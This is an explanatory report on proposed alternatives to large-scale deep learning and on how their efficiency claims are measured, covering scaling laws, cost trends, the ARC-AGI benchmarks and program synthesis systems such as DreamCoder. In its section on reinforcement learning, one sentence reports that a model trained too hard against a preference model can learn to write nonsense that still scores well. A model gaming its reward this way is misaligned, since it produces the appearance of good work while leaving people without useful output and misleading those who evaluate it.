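# Proposed successors to large-scale deep learning and the evidence for their claimed efficiency gains

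## What deep learning is and what a successor would replace

Deep learning is the method behind most of the prominent AI systems of the past decade, from chatbots to programs that write software. Instead of writing rules for a task, engineers set up a neural network, a large formula with adjustable numbers. A training procedure then changes those numbers until the formula's outputs fit a body of examples. The largest networks contain hundreds of billions of these numbers or more, and training them takes enormous amounts of text, computing time and electricity. Several groups of researchers believe that another way of building AI could do the same work with far fewer resources. Some would keep neural networks but change how they learn, some would use short computer programs instead, and some would use different chips. Proposals this different are easier to compare by identifying which part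 of deep learning each would replace.

### Networks, weights and gradients

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) shows that without a nonlinear function between them, two layers reduce algebraically to one.

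In one of Hanada's examples, a small network takes in a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit as 784 numbers and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. It has two layers of four units between input and output, with 3,192 weights and 18 biases in total. After training, it identifies more than 80% of digits correctly, compared with about 90% for a plain linear model with no layers in between.

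Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss, and a way to reduce it. For example, a simple network might have one input, one hidden unit, one output and only two weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The input is 2 and the correct answer is 6.

- Forward: the hidden unit computes 1 × 2 = 2, which ReLU leaves alone. The output is 2 × 2 = 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is ½(4 − 6)² = 2.
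- Backward, at the output: the loss changes at a rate of 4 − 6 = −2 per unit of output. Since w₂ multiplies a hidden value of 2, the rate for w₂ is −2 × 2 = −4.
- Backward, one layer down: the hidden value reaches the output through w₂, so its rate is −2 × 2 = −4. Since w₁ multiplies an input of 2, the rate for w₁ is −4 × 2 = −8.
- Update: move each weight a little against its rate. With a step size of 0.01, w₁ becomes 1.08 and w₂ becomes 2.04. The output rises to about 4.41 and the loss drops from 2 to about 1.27.

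The list of rates, here (−8, −4), is the gradient. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient, and backpropagation is the layer-by-layer calculation that produced it. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, because going through the whole dataset every time would take too much computation.

Backpropagation saves compute by reusing calculations. Nudging each weight separately to see how the loss changes would take about a million forward passes for a network with a million weights. Backpropagation needs one forward pass and one backward pass that takes a similar amount of compute, as Hanada points out. The example also shows the features that critics object to. The rate for w₁ depended on w₂, a weight elsewhere in the network, and on the error at the output. The computer also had to keep the hidden value in memory until the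 backward pass. A connection in a brain has no obvious access to the other weight, the error or the stored value.

Deep networks are also harder to train because the backward pass multiplies the signal by one factor per layer. If each factor is about one half, twenty layers shrink the signal to about a millionth. Modern networks avoid this with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, so the signal can travel back undiminished.

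### From predicting text to solving problems

Nearly all large language models use a network design called the transformer, which dates from 2017. It first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of numbers, a vector. Its main operation is attention, which lets each token draw information from the others. From every token's vector the network computes three more, a query q, a key k and a value v, using weights it has learned. The match between token t and token s is the product q_t · k_s. The network then turns these matches into shares that add up to one, and token t receives the average of the values weighted by those shares:

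share of s = exp(q_t · k_s) / Σ exp(q_t · k_r), summed over every token r that t may look at.

In Hanada's illustration, the name "Franklin" should pick up one set of associations near "DNA" and another near "$100 bill". After attention, a small ordinary network processes each position separately, and the transformer stacks many such blocks. Older language networks processed text one word at a time, but a transformer in training processes all positions at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. However, attention compares every pair of positions, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length.

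In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The text needs no human labels, and predicting it involves many other tasks. For example, some web pages quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model that can translate predicts those pages better. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion weights, could often learn a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

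Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and gradient descent makes the rewarded answers more probable. The gradient of the average reward is the average of R × ∇ log π, where R is an answer's reward and π is the probability the model gave it. Pretraining uses the same gradient, ∇ log π, so the same training method works here. The reward can come from a second network that imitates human preferences, but Hanada warns that a model trained too hard against such a network can learn to write nonsense that still scores well.

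Tasks with checkable answers provide a more reliable reward. Hanada asks for the price of an orange when five apples cost $15 and six apples with two oranges cost $30. In February 2025 ChatGPT answered $5 when told to leave out its reasoning, and the correct $6 when told to explain. A program can check the answer just by comparing the final number with 6. Since worked steps tend to precede right answers, rewarding right answers also makes the model more likely to work through steps. The same method applies to software that must pass tests and to proofs that a computer can verify, but it helps little where no one can write such a check.

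Researchers kept enlarging these models because the returns were predictable. Over many orders of magnitude, the loss falls as a power of the resources used, a pattern called a scaling law. The exponents that Hanada reproduces are small: 0.076 for the number of weights, 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations). Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 11%, and a thousand times lowers it by about 29%. Small reductions still matter because they compound over a text, so lowering the loss by 0.05 per word makes a hundred-word passage about 150 times more probable under the model.

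Because the curve is so flat, a successor that learns modestly better can appear to save a lot of compute. On these exponents, a method that reached a 5% lower loss with the same compute would match a baseline given nearly three times as much. Such improvements also occur within ordinary deep learning. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same compute because its developers used a smaller network (70 billion weights instead of 280 billion) and four times as much text.

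By late 2026, the leading deep learning systems can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that had been open for decades. A successor has to beat these systems, which are still improving. Their basic parts have hardly changed. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) note in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, a guide for beginners, that the core ideas of a 2015 textbook are all present in current frontier models. No other way of training neural networks has caught up with backpropagation. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) surveyed the literature up to June 2026 and found the largest demonstrated systems concentrated among those that use backpropagation or something close to it.

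### Three questions that define a paradigm

People in the field call many things a new paradigm, including changes that any deep learning team could adopt within weeks. A stricter use of the word asks three questions about a way of building AI:

1. What does the system learn: weights, or explicit programs?
2. What directs the learning: a gradient computed across the whole network, a local rule at each connection, or search and selection among candidates?
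3. What does it run on: chips built for multiplying large matrices, or something else?

Deep learning stores what it learns in weights, adjusts them using a global gradient, and runs on GPUs or similar chips. A proposal that changes none of these three, however useful, is an improvement to deep learning rather than a successor. This distinction matters because such improvements soon become available to the deep learning systems that proposed successors are compared against.

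Other authors divide the subject differently. Al Mubasher and Awad treat a network's internal dynamics, its learning rule and its hardware as "three coupled levers". A review of vision models, *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, names the objective, the learning rule and the architecture as the central design choices. The three questions omit both architecture and objective, and that omission decides some hard cases.

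Mamba is a language model design that doesn't use attention. It compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size state and updates that state at each token, roughly h_new = A·h_old + B·x, where x is the incoming token and B itself depends on x. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the text's length, whereas attention's grows with the square of the length. Al Mubasher and Awad report that Mamba matches transformers at language modelling up to about 3 billion weights, though models of its type do worse at copying and at retrieving details from earlier in the text. But backpropagation still sets Mamba's weights, on the same chips, and the survey puts it in the same cell as the transformer, so it would still be deep learning even if it replaced the transformer everywhere. The same is true of the transformer variant that Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) derive from a principle of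 data compression in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They offer it as an alternative to a practice they call "largely inductive and trial-and-error", and if they are right, there is plenty of room for gains without a change of paradigm.

A language model that writes code is harder to classify. Its training produced weights, so a model that writes a script, runs it and discards it is ordinary deep learning. If the weights stay fixed while the surrounding system tests many scripts, keeps the ones that work and builds later ones from them, the system is a hybrid. The part that improves is then a collection of programs, and selection directs the improvement. Learning the new task may take very little compute, but it depends on a pretrained model that took a lot of compute to train, and a fair account of the saving has to include that training.

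The third case is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA hides part of an image or video and predicts an abstract summary of the hidden part rather than its pixels. It is usually trained by backpropagation on GPUs, in which case all three answers stay the same and only the objective is new. Someone could fairly object that the objective is also a basic design choice, and that this is the change that matters. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, hypothesised that the brain optimises different objectives in different regions. If so, better objectives might account for much of its efficiency. That would be a reason to expect large savings from a JEPA, but it would not make them hard for ordinary deep learning to copy.

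Other candidates change one of the answers and keep the rest. Feedback alignment, a rule for training networks without exact backpropagation, keeps the weights and the chips but sends the error backward through fixed random numbers. In the two-weight example, a random number would replace w₂ in the second backward step. Large spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses only when an internal voltage crosses a threshold, typically keep a smoothed version of backpropagation but change the chips. They train on GPUs and move to brain-like chips only afterwards, so any energy saving comes from using the network, not from training it.

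Al Mubasher and Awad sorted 32 pairings of network type and learning rule. Sixteen used a global gradient, seven an approximate or indirect one, six local rules, and three other objectives. The two researchers caution that the counts describe their chosen set and not the whole literature. They also argue that changing one element at a time may understate an idea's value, because today's chips suit the large matrix multiplications that backpropagation needs and handle sparse local updates poorly. A new learning rule can therefore do worse on a GPU partly because of the hardware. This argument has limits, though, because brain-like chips already exist and Al Mubasher and Awad found no rule for them that rivals backpropagation in deep networks.

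### The candidates

Seven families of proposals recur in the debate, and their advocates promise different savings:

- Program synthesis searches for a short program that reproduces the observed examples, and promises learning from a handful of examples where a network might need thousands.
- Neurosymbolic systems combine networks with explicit rules or code, for instance by having a network write a model of its surroundings, and promise to need far less trial and error.
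- Small recursive networks apply the same few layers to a draft answer many times over, and promise strong reasoning on puzzles from a tiny fraction of a language model's weights.
- Predictive world models such as JEPAs learn how an environment changes, and promise to save the data and effort that other models spend on unpredictable detail.
- Local learning rules adjust each connection using only what is available at that connection, and promise training with less memory and less movement of data.
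- Spiking networks on brain-like chips promise mainly speed and lower energy use, the case that the physicist Mihai Petrovici makes in The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026).
- Open-ended evolution breeds new problems along with their solutions, and promises discoveries that training towards a fixed goal would miss, with less dependence on data from people.

The boldest forecast is for a paradigm that no one has yet worked out. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects it to reach human-level ability with a thousandth or less of today's training compute.

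## How efficiency gains are measured

Byrnes's forecast is about training compute, while program synthesis promises to save examples and brain-like chips promise to save energy. A system can save one of these resources by spending more of another, so a claim of efficiency needs a resource attached. Eight of them come up in the debate:

| Resource | Usual unit | What a low figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
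| Training data | Examples, tokens or hours of experience | Many passes over the same data |
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations (FLOP) | Failed runs, and other models that wrote the training data |
| Compute per answer | Operations per question | A long and expensive training run |
| Parameters | Number of weights and biases | How often the system reuses each one |
| Energy | Joules or kilowatt-hours | Training, if the figure covers only use |
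| Money | Dollars per question or task | Discounts, and losses that investors cover |
| Actions | Moves in a game or other environment | Computation between moves |
| Human research effort | Person-years | Knowledge that people built in by hand |

These figures don't always rise and fall together, even for ordinary networks. Chinchilla has a quarter as many weights as Gopher but took as much compute to train. The number of weights is a particularly poor guide to how much compute a network uses, since a network can apply the same weights once per answer or hundreds of times.

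### The efficiency multiplier

The efficiency multiplier is the amount of a resource a baseline needs divided by the amount a challenger needs to reach the same performance. The same experiment can show a saving in one resource and an increase in another. Suppose an ordinary network needs 50,000 labelled pictures to reach 90% accuracy and a new method needs 500. The multiplier for data is 100. But if the ordinary network goes through its pictures 10 times and the new method goes through its own 2,000 times, using the same compute per picture, the ordinary network processes 500,000 pictures and the new method processes a million. The new method therefore uses twice as much training compute, a multiplier of 0.5.

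Many comparisons give both systems the same resources and report the difference in scores. Converting that difference into an efficiency multiplier requires knowing how much more the baseline would need to reach the same score. Where the scaling curve is flat, it can need much more. With the scaling exponents given earlier, a 5% lower loss required nearly three times the compute. The challenger must also match the baseline on the work it is supposed to take over, because matching a chatbot on one kind of puzzle doesn't show that a program can match it at translation.

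The baseline also has to match the new system. A fair comparison for a system built to solve one kind of puzzle is an ordinary network trained on that puzzle with the same data, tuning and budget. A general language model also had to learn law, French and programming, so its size shows little about what the puzzle requires. Matching can also help the new method, because engineers have tuned transformers for years, whereas the new method may have had a few months of work from a small team. This difference may explain some of the gap between them.

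An efficiency comparison has to count every cost, including pretraining. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and each new task then costs $1, while a baseline without pretraining costs $1,000 per task. Over a thousand tasks, the pretrained system costs about $100,000 per task, a hundred times as much as the baseline. Over ten million tasks, it costs $11 per task and is about 90 times cheaper. A customer can reasonably spread the cost of pretraining this way, but someone who proposes to replace large-scale deep learning can't, because the pretrained model would not exist without it.

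Hand-built knowledge is harder to measure, but it can determine a result. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on a benchmark of unfamiliar games, describes a test of "harnesses", software that manages a model's memory, tools and strategy. Researchers built the harnesses with three of the games in mind. One harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on one further game the model scored 0% with or without it. If a harness works only on games that fit its designers' ideas, part of the apparent efficiency gain comes from the designers' effort.

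### Savings that shrink with scale

A multiplier measured in a small experiment may not hold in a large one. Suppose the incumbent's error is C^-0.10 and the challenger's is 0.5·C^-0.05, where C is training compute in units of the smallest experiment. At C = 1, the incumbent's error is 1 and the challenger's is 0.5. The incumbent's error falls to 0.5 when C = 2^10, or 1,024, so the challenger's multiplier at C = 1 is 1,024.

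However, the challenger's error falls more slowly as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that an incumbent needs 1,024·√C to match a challenger that uses C, so the multiplier is 1,024/√C:

| Compute C | Incumbent's error | Challenger's error | Compute the incumbent needs to match | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 2^15 | 32 |
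| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2^20 | 1 |
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 0.125 | 0.18 | 2^25 | 1/32 |

The advantage disappears where the curves cross, at about a million times the compute of the smallest experiment. If that experiment took 10^19 operations, the curves would cross at around 10^25 operations.

If the challenger's error were instead 0.5·C^-0.10, with the same exponent as the incumbent's, its gain would be a constant factor, with a multiplier of 1,024 at every scale. At C = 1 this challenger also has an error of 0.5, so a single small experiment isn't enough to distinguish it from the one whose advantage disappears. A second experiment with a thousand times the compute would be enough, because the multiplier would still be 1,024 for this challenger but 32 for the other. A claim of large savings at frontier scale therefore needs results at several sizes, and the extrapolation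 gets riskier the further the frontier lies beyond the largest size tested.

The curves can also cross in the challenger's favour. A challenger with an error of 2·C^-0.15 would need about a hundred times the incumbent's compute to match the incumbent's error at C = 1, but their errors would be equal at C = 2^20 and the challenger's would be lower beyond that. So a poor result in a small experiment doesn't prove that a method is worthless. But its advocates still have to show that it has a steeper slope, which most methods that do badly at small scale lack.

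### How fast the baseline moves

The incumbent's curve also shifts from year to year, as developers find better network designs, training methods and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. Their team, from the research group Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

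capability = k·log(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168) each year, or about six.

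At sixfold a year, a thousandfold gain equals about 3.9 years of ordinary progress (log 1,000 / log 6). The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. One LLaMA generation gives a rate of four, which would make it 5 years, and another gives 20, which would make it 2.3. The range that Ho and colleagues report runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. They left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, because the figures would not include the larger model's compute. They also assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked the data to test this, and noted that compute needs might be falling faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21.

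The age of a baseline matters because ordinary models also become more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about sixfold a year, it falls about 36-fold in two years. A new method that needs a thirtieth of the compute of a two-year-old model may therefore be no better than an ordinary model trained today.

Comparing an efficiency gain with years of progress shows how large it is, but doesn't make it worthless. A challenger with a thousandfold lead would keep it if it could adopt the same improvements as everyone else. Cleaner training data would probably help many new methods, but a faster way of computing attention wouldn't help a method that doesn't use attention.

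### The price of an answer

The cost of using AI has fallen faster than the compute needed to train it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Over about three years, that cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

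The cost fell seven- to tenfold a year for game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. It fell faster for newer abilities, at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reached a given score but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up.

A thousandfold fall in price takes about 2.7 years at a rate of 13-fold a year. This can't be substituted for the 3.9 years above, because price per answer and training compute can move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model for unusually long, which uses more training compute but makes each answer cheaper. Prices also fall when chips improve or profit margins shrink. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that prices fall five- to tenfold a year and attributes this to economic forces, hardware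 and algorithms together.

A different method gives a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices for text and code models to estimate how the price per token changed for a given level of capability. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. One reason for the gap is that Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest option at each level of capability. The task data also covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, and Zhu accepts that these data cannot test Epoch's result. A challenger that promises cheap answers competes with the cheapest existing model, so Epoch's series is more relevant, even if 13 is not exact.

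### Intelligence as efficient learning

None of these rates measures how quickly a system learns something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence should be defined as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and how far the tasks go beyond both. On this definition, playing chess well is weak evidence of intelligence if the system needed millions of practice games, since enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill.

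Chollet released the first ARC-AGI benchmark with that paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, to keep prior knowledge roughly equal between people and machines. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take several steps. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 in the original.

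Both benchmarks limit the number of examples within a task, but they can't limit what a system trained on beforehand. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes something like this happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 matched number codes to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. A system that needs only three examples to solve a puzzle may therefore have already trained on a vast number of similar ones, and Chollet's definition would count all of that experience.

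ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers deliberately gave the private ones different mechanics. To keep the games distinct, they checked for pairs that one program could solve with at least 50% less code than two separate solutions combined, since such games were probably too similar.

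### Scoring actions against people

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) divides these actions into exploration, which uncovers the rules, and execution, which applies them. Counting both on a first attempt measures how much experience the player needed. The winner of the preview competition, a small network that learned which actions change the screen, completed 18 levels but used 255,964 actions.

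The benchmark's score is called relative human action efficiency. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

(human baseline actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Take a five-level game and a system that matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 32%. Without the squaring it would be 43%. The total is the average over all games, and no game can count for more than 100%.

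The squared penalty is meant to keep brute-force search from scoring well, but it also obscures early progress. A system that doubles its efficiency by cutting its actions from 20 times the human number to 10 times raises its score on the level only from 0.25% to 1%. The pseudonymous forum writer momom2 objects that the metric is informative only close to human performance. This is a drawback for immature systems, whose efficiency gains would be clearer from raw action counts.

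The human baseline has caused more argument. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. Scores on each level were capped at 100%. ARC Prize later changed the baseline to the median player who finished the level, and raised the cap. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explained that one unlucky early choice could lower a player's score however well they played afterwards, and that one weak level could keep a player below 100% even if they were far ahead on most others. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

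But the median leaves out everyone who failed. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one. In its records for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, players finished every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game, only 2 of 14 succeeded. The foundation has published no average human score, and momom2's rough guess is 40% to 80%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that the "100%" for *ARC-AGI-2* also meant at least two solvers per task, and its author knew of no one who had solved the whole semi-private test. The current baseline is a sensible target for a machine because it reflects people who worked the game out, but 100% is well above what a typical person would score.

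The choice of baseline now matters less for the strongest systems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels in one setup. But the harness made a large difference. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, so a challenger compared only with the weaker setup would face a poor baseline. The action count also excludes computation between moves, and Astra used a lot of it. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

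## Program synthesis: learning by searching for short programs

Each ARC-AGI grid puzzle provides only a few examples of an exact rule. Program synthesis searches for that rule as code, generating candidate programs and running them until one reproduces the examples. It differs from deep learning in two of the features that define a paradigm: the system learns a program instead of weights, and search directs the learning instead of a gradient. The search can run on ordinary processors.

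### Searching for a program that fits

The search needs a language, a set of basic operations (primitives) from which to build programs. A toy language for lists of numbers might have four primitives: reverse, sort, double (multiply every number by two) and drop (remove the first number). In two examples, the hidden rule turns [3, 1, 2] into [4, 2, 6] and [5, 4] into [8, 10].

1. Run every one-step program on the first example. Reverse gives 2, 1, 3. Sort gives 1, 2, 3. Double gives 6, 2, 4. Drop gives 1, 2. None of them matches.
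2. Go on to the 16 two-step programs. "Reverse, then double" gives 4, 2, 6, which matches.
3. Run that program on the second example. It gives 8, 10, which also matches.
4. Stop, and use the program on new lists.

The search tries shorter programs before longer ones, so the first program that fits is also one of the shortest. Without this preference, the search could return a program that only stores the two examples and their answers, and so is useless on a third list.

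The principle of minimum description length makes the preference exact. It selects the program that minimizes

length of the program + length of the data once the program is known,

with both lengths in bits. Picking one of four primitives takes two bits, so "reverse, then double" takes about four. The stored table contains ten numbers, which at four bits each take 40. A third example would make the table longer but not the program. The second term allows for noise, because a simple program plus a short list of exceptions can take fewer bits than a complicated program with no exceptions.

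### Why a short program can generalize

A few examples can be enough to learn a short program, because there are so few short programs that a wrong one is unlikely to fit by luck. Longer programs need more examples. Suppose a language has 30 primitives, and a wrong program has one chance in 1,000 of matching any given example, and so one chance in a billion of matching three. There are 900 two-step programs, so the chance that any wrong one matches all three examples is about one in a million. There are 5.9 × 10^14 ten-step programs, so about 590,000 wrong ones would match all three. With six examples, the expected number of wrong ten-step programs that match drops below 0.001.

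The calculation treats each example as an independent test, which isn't always right. A program that sorts a list and one that returns it unchanged agree on every list that is already in order, so a hundred such examples would not distinguish them. The rule also has to be short in the chosen language, and the toy language has no program for adding up a list.

The right program, once found, works on inputs unlike the examples. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* illustrates this with sorting. A network needs a huge amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and needs retraining for lists of ten, whereas a few lines of code sort a list of any length. But programs do badly at some tasks. In the same book, Chollet expects that recognizing handwritten digits without machine learning would take thousands of lines of code and might reach 90% accuracy,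 about the same as Hanada's plain linear model.

Deep learning can also benefit from a preference for short descriptions. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data, so it already measures the second term, the length of the data given the model. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu solved ARC-AGI puzzles with a neural network whose only objective was to compress the puzzle it was given.

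### The cost of search

The toy search had to consider at most 20 programs. With 30 primitives and ten steps, there are 30^10, or about 5.9 × 10^14, possible programs. A computer that tests a million a second would need 19 years to try them all, and an eleventh step would raise that to about 560 years. The search space is usually even larger in real languages, because their operations take arguments and their programs can branch.

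Programmers have found ways to avoid testing every candidate. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) describes one that uses a solver, a tool for deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The synthesizer finds a program that is correct on a few inputs, and the solver then looks for an input on which the program is wrong. The synthesizer adds that input to its list and repeats the cycle. A single counterexample can eliminate an enormous number of candidates, but Fitzgerald's synthesizer still hadn't solved some of the harder benchmark problems when he stopped waiting.

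A guide can shorten the search much more. Suppose a neural network uses the examples to assign a probability to each possible next step, and always gives the right step a probability of 1/3. The right ten-step program then has a probability of (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. Since the probabilities of all ten-step programs add up to one, at most 59,049 of them can be at least that likely. A search that starts with the most likely programs therefore needs at most about 59,000 tries, which cuts the search by a factor of ten billion and takes 0.06 seconds at the same speed.

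The saving depends heavily on the quality of the guide. If it gave each right step a probability of 1/10, the search could need ten billion tries, or nearly three hours. Even if it gave nine of the steps a probability of 1/3, a single step at one in a million could raise the total to about 20 billion tries. A guide is therefore least useful on problems unlike those it trained on, which is where program synthesis is supposed to have its advantage.

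### DreamCoder's two kinds of learning

Engineers traditionally designed the language by hand for each subject, and often the search method too. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) built DreamCoder, which learns both. They describe the difficulty of search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. A library of reusable routines reduces the depth, because one call can replace many steps, though each new routine adds a choice. A neural network that learns which routines suit a problem reduces the effective breadth.

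The program DreamCoder found for sorting lists needs 32 function calls when written in the system's starting language, and brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it. With the learned library, the same program needs five calls, and the search took less than ten minutes.

DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases, where x is a task, ρ a program, L the library and Q the network's guess about which programs will solve a task:

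- **Wake:** for each task, search for the program that maximizes P(x|ρ) · P(ρ|L). The first factor measures how well the program explains the examples. The second is higher for programs that are short when written with the current library. The search tries programs in order of their probability under Q and keeps up to five solutions per task.
- **Abstraction:** choose the library that maximizes P(L) times the product, over all tasks, of the best P(x|ρ) · P(ρ|L) that any rewriting of the solution can reach. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a minimum description length problem, the length of the library plus the length of the solutions written with it.
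- **Dreaming:** train Q to predict solutions from examples.

Abstraction has to find similarities that may not be obvious in the code. In one case, DreamCoder had a program that doubled each number in a list and another that subtracted one from each. Each contained its own version of the same loop. Rewriting them exposed the common part, a routine that applies any function to every item, which programmers call "map". The code could be rewritten in about 10^14 ways, and listing them all would have taken centuries. Ellis and colleagues devised a data structure that represents them with about a million nodes and takes a computer minutes to build.

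DreamCoder typically has 100 to 200 training tasks in a subject, too few to train a large network, so it generates more data through a process called dreaming. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create new problems, solves those problems and trains the network on the solutions. Half of the training material comes from these solutions and half from solutions to real tasks. As the library grows, the random programs become more like real ones and the network learns more from them.

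DreamCoder was tested on 108 text-editing problems from a competition. A task might be to turn "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." after seeing "Alan Turing" become "A.T." With ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Under the competition's more generous limits it solved 84.3%, two problems more than the competition's best system, which solved 82.4%. However, DreamCoder used a single library it had learned, while the competition supplied a separate hand-made library for every problem. DreamCoder also learned to solve nearly 100% of the test tasks in drawing pictures and building block towers, where no alternative passed 60%. The alternatives included versions of DreamCoder without the library learning or without the network, so both parts contributed.

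Ellis and colleagues also gave the system numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. Starting with arithmetic and general routines for handling lists, it found 93% of the laws and identities after eight cycles. It first built vector operations, then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electric force.

Learning usually took about a day on 20 to 100 CPUs, which is very little compute for a system that can learn a new concept from five to fifteen examples. However, the comparisons were all with other methods of finding programs, not with an ordinary network trained to produce the answers directly, so they don't measure the system's efficiency relative to deep learning.

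### Chollet, Knoop and Ndea

Chollet is the best-known advocate of program synthesis as a route to human-level AI. In October 2024, he and Mike Knoop, co-founders of the ARC Prize, argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning alone would not be enough to win the contest, and proposed that entrants use both methods (Knoop and Chollet, 2024). *Deep Learning with Python* explains the reasoning. Program search can work from a couple of examples, but the number of candidate programs explodes. Experienced programmers avoid this problem because they think of only a handful of approaches, and Chollet expects a network trained on millions of successful searches to develop similar intuition. He therefore sees program synthesis as a complement to deep learning rather than a replacement for it.

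The boundary between program synthesis and deep learning is hard to draw. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in December 2024, Chollet described it as "a form of deep learning-guided program search", in remarks reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. The "programs" were chains of reasoning in ordinary language. If those count, every reasoning model already does program synthesis, and the term no longer describes an alternative to deep learning. Chains of reasoning also lack the main benefit of code, which is that an interpreter executes each step exactly.

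In January 2025 Chollet and Knoop announced Ndea, a company to develop program synthesis guided by deep learning. According to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*, Chollet saw "a small but real chance" of AI that learns at least as efficiently as people.

In April 2026 the company Ndea said it was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", based on what it calls symbolic descent. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview with him, describes the idea as a symbolic counterpart of gradient descent that would find the shortest symbolic model of the data. Chollet expects such models to need far less training data, cost less to run and generalize better. According to the summary, he estimates the chance of success at around 10% to 15%.

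Gradient descent works because a small change in a weight usually makes a small change in the error. Replacing one primitive in a program, however, can change the output completely, and a program one step from correct may score no better than a random one. Symbolic descent would need some other signal that a partly correct program is close to correct, and finding one is an unsolved problem.

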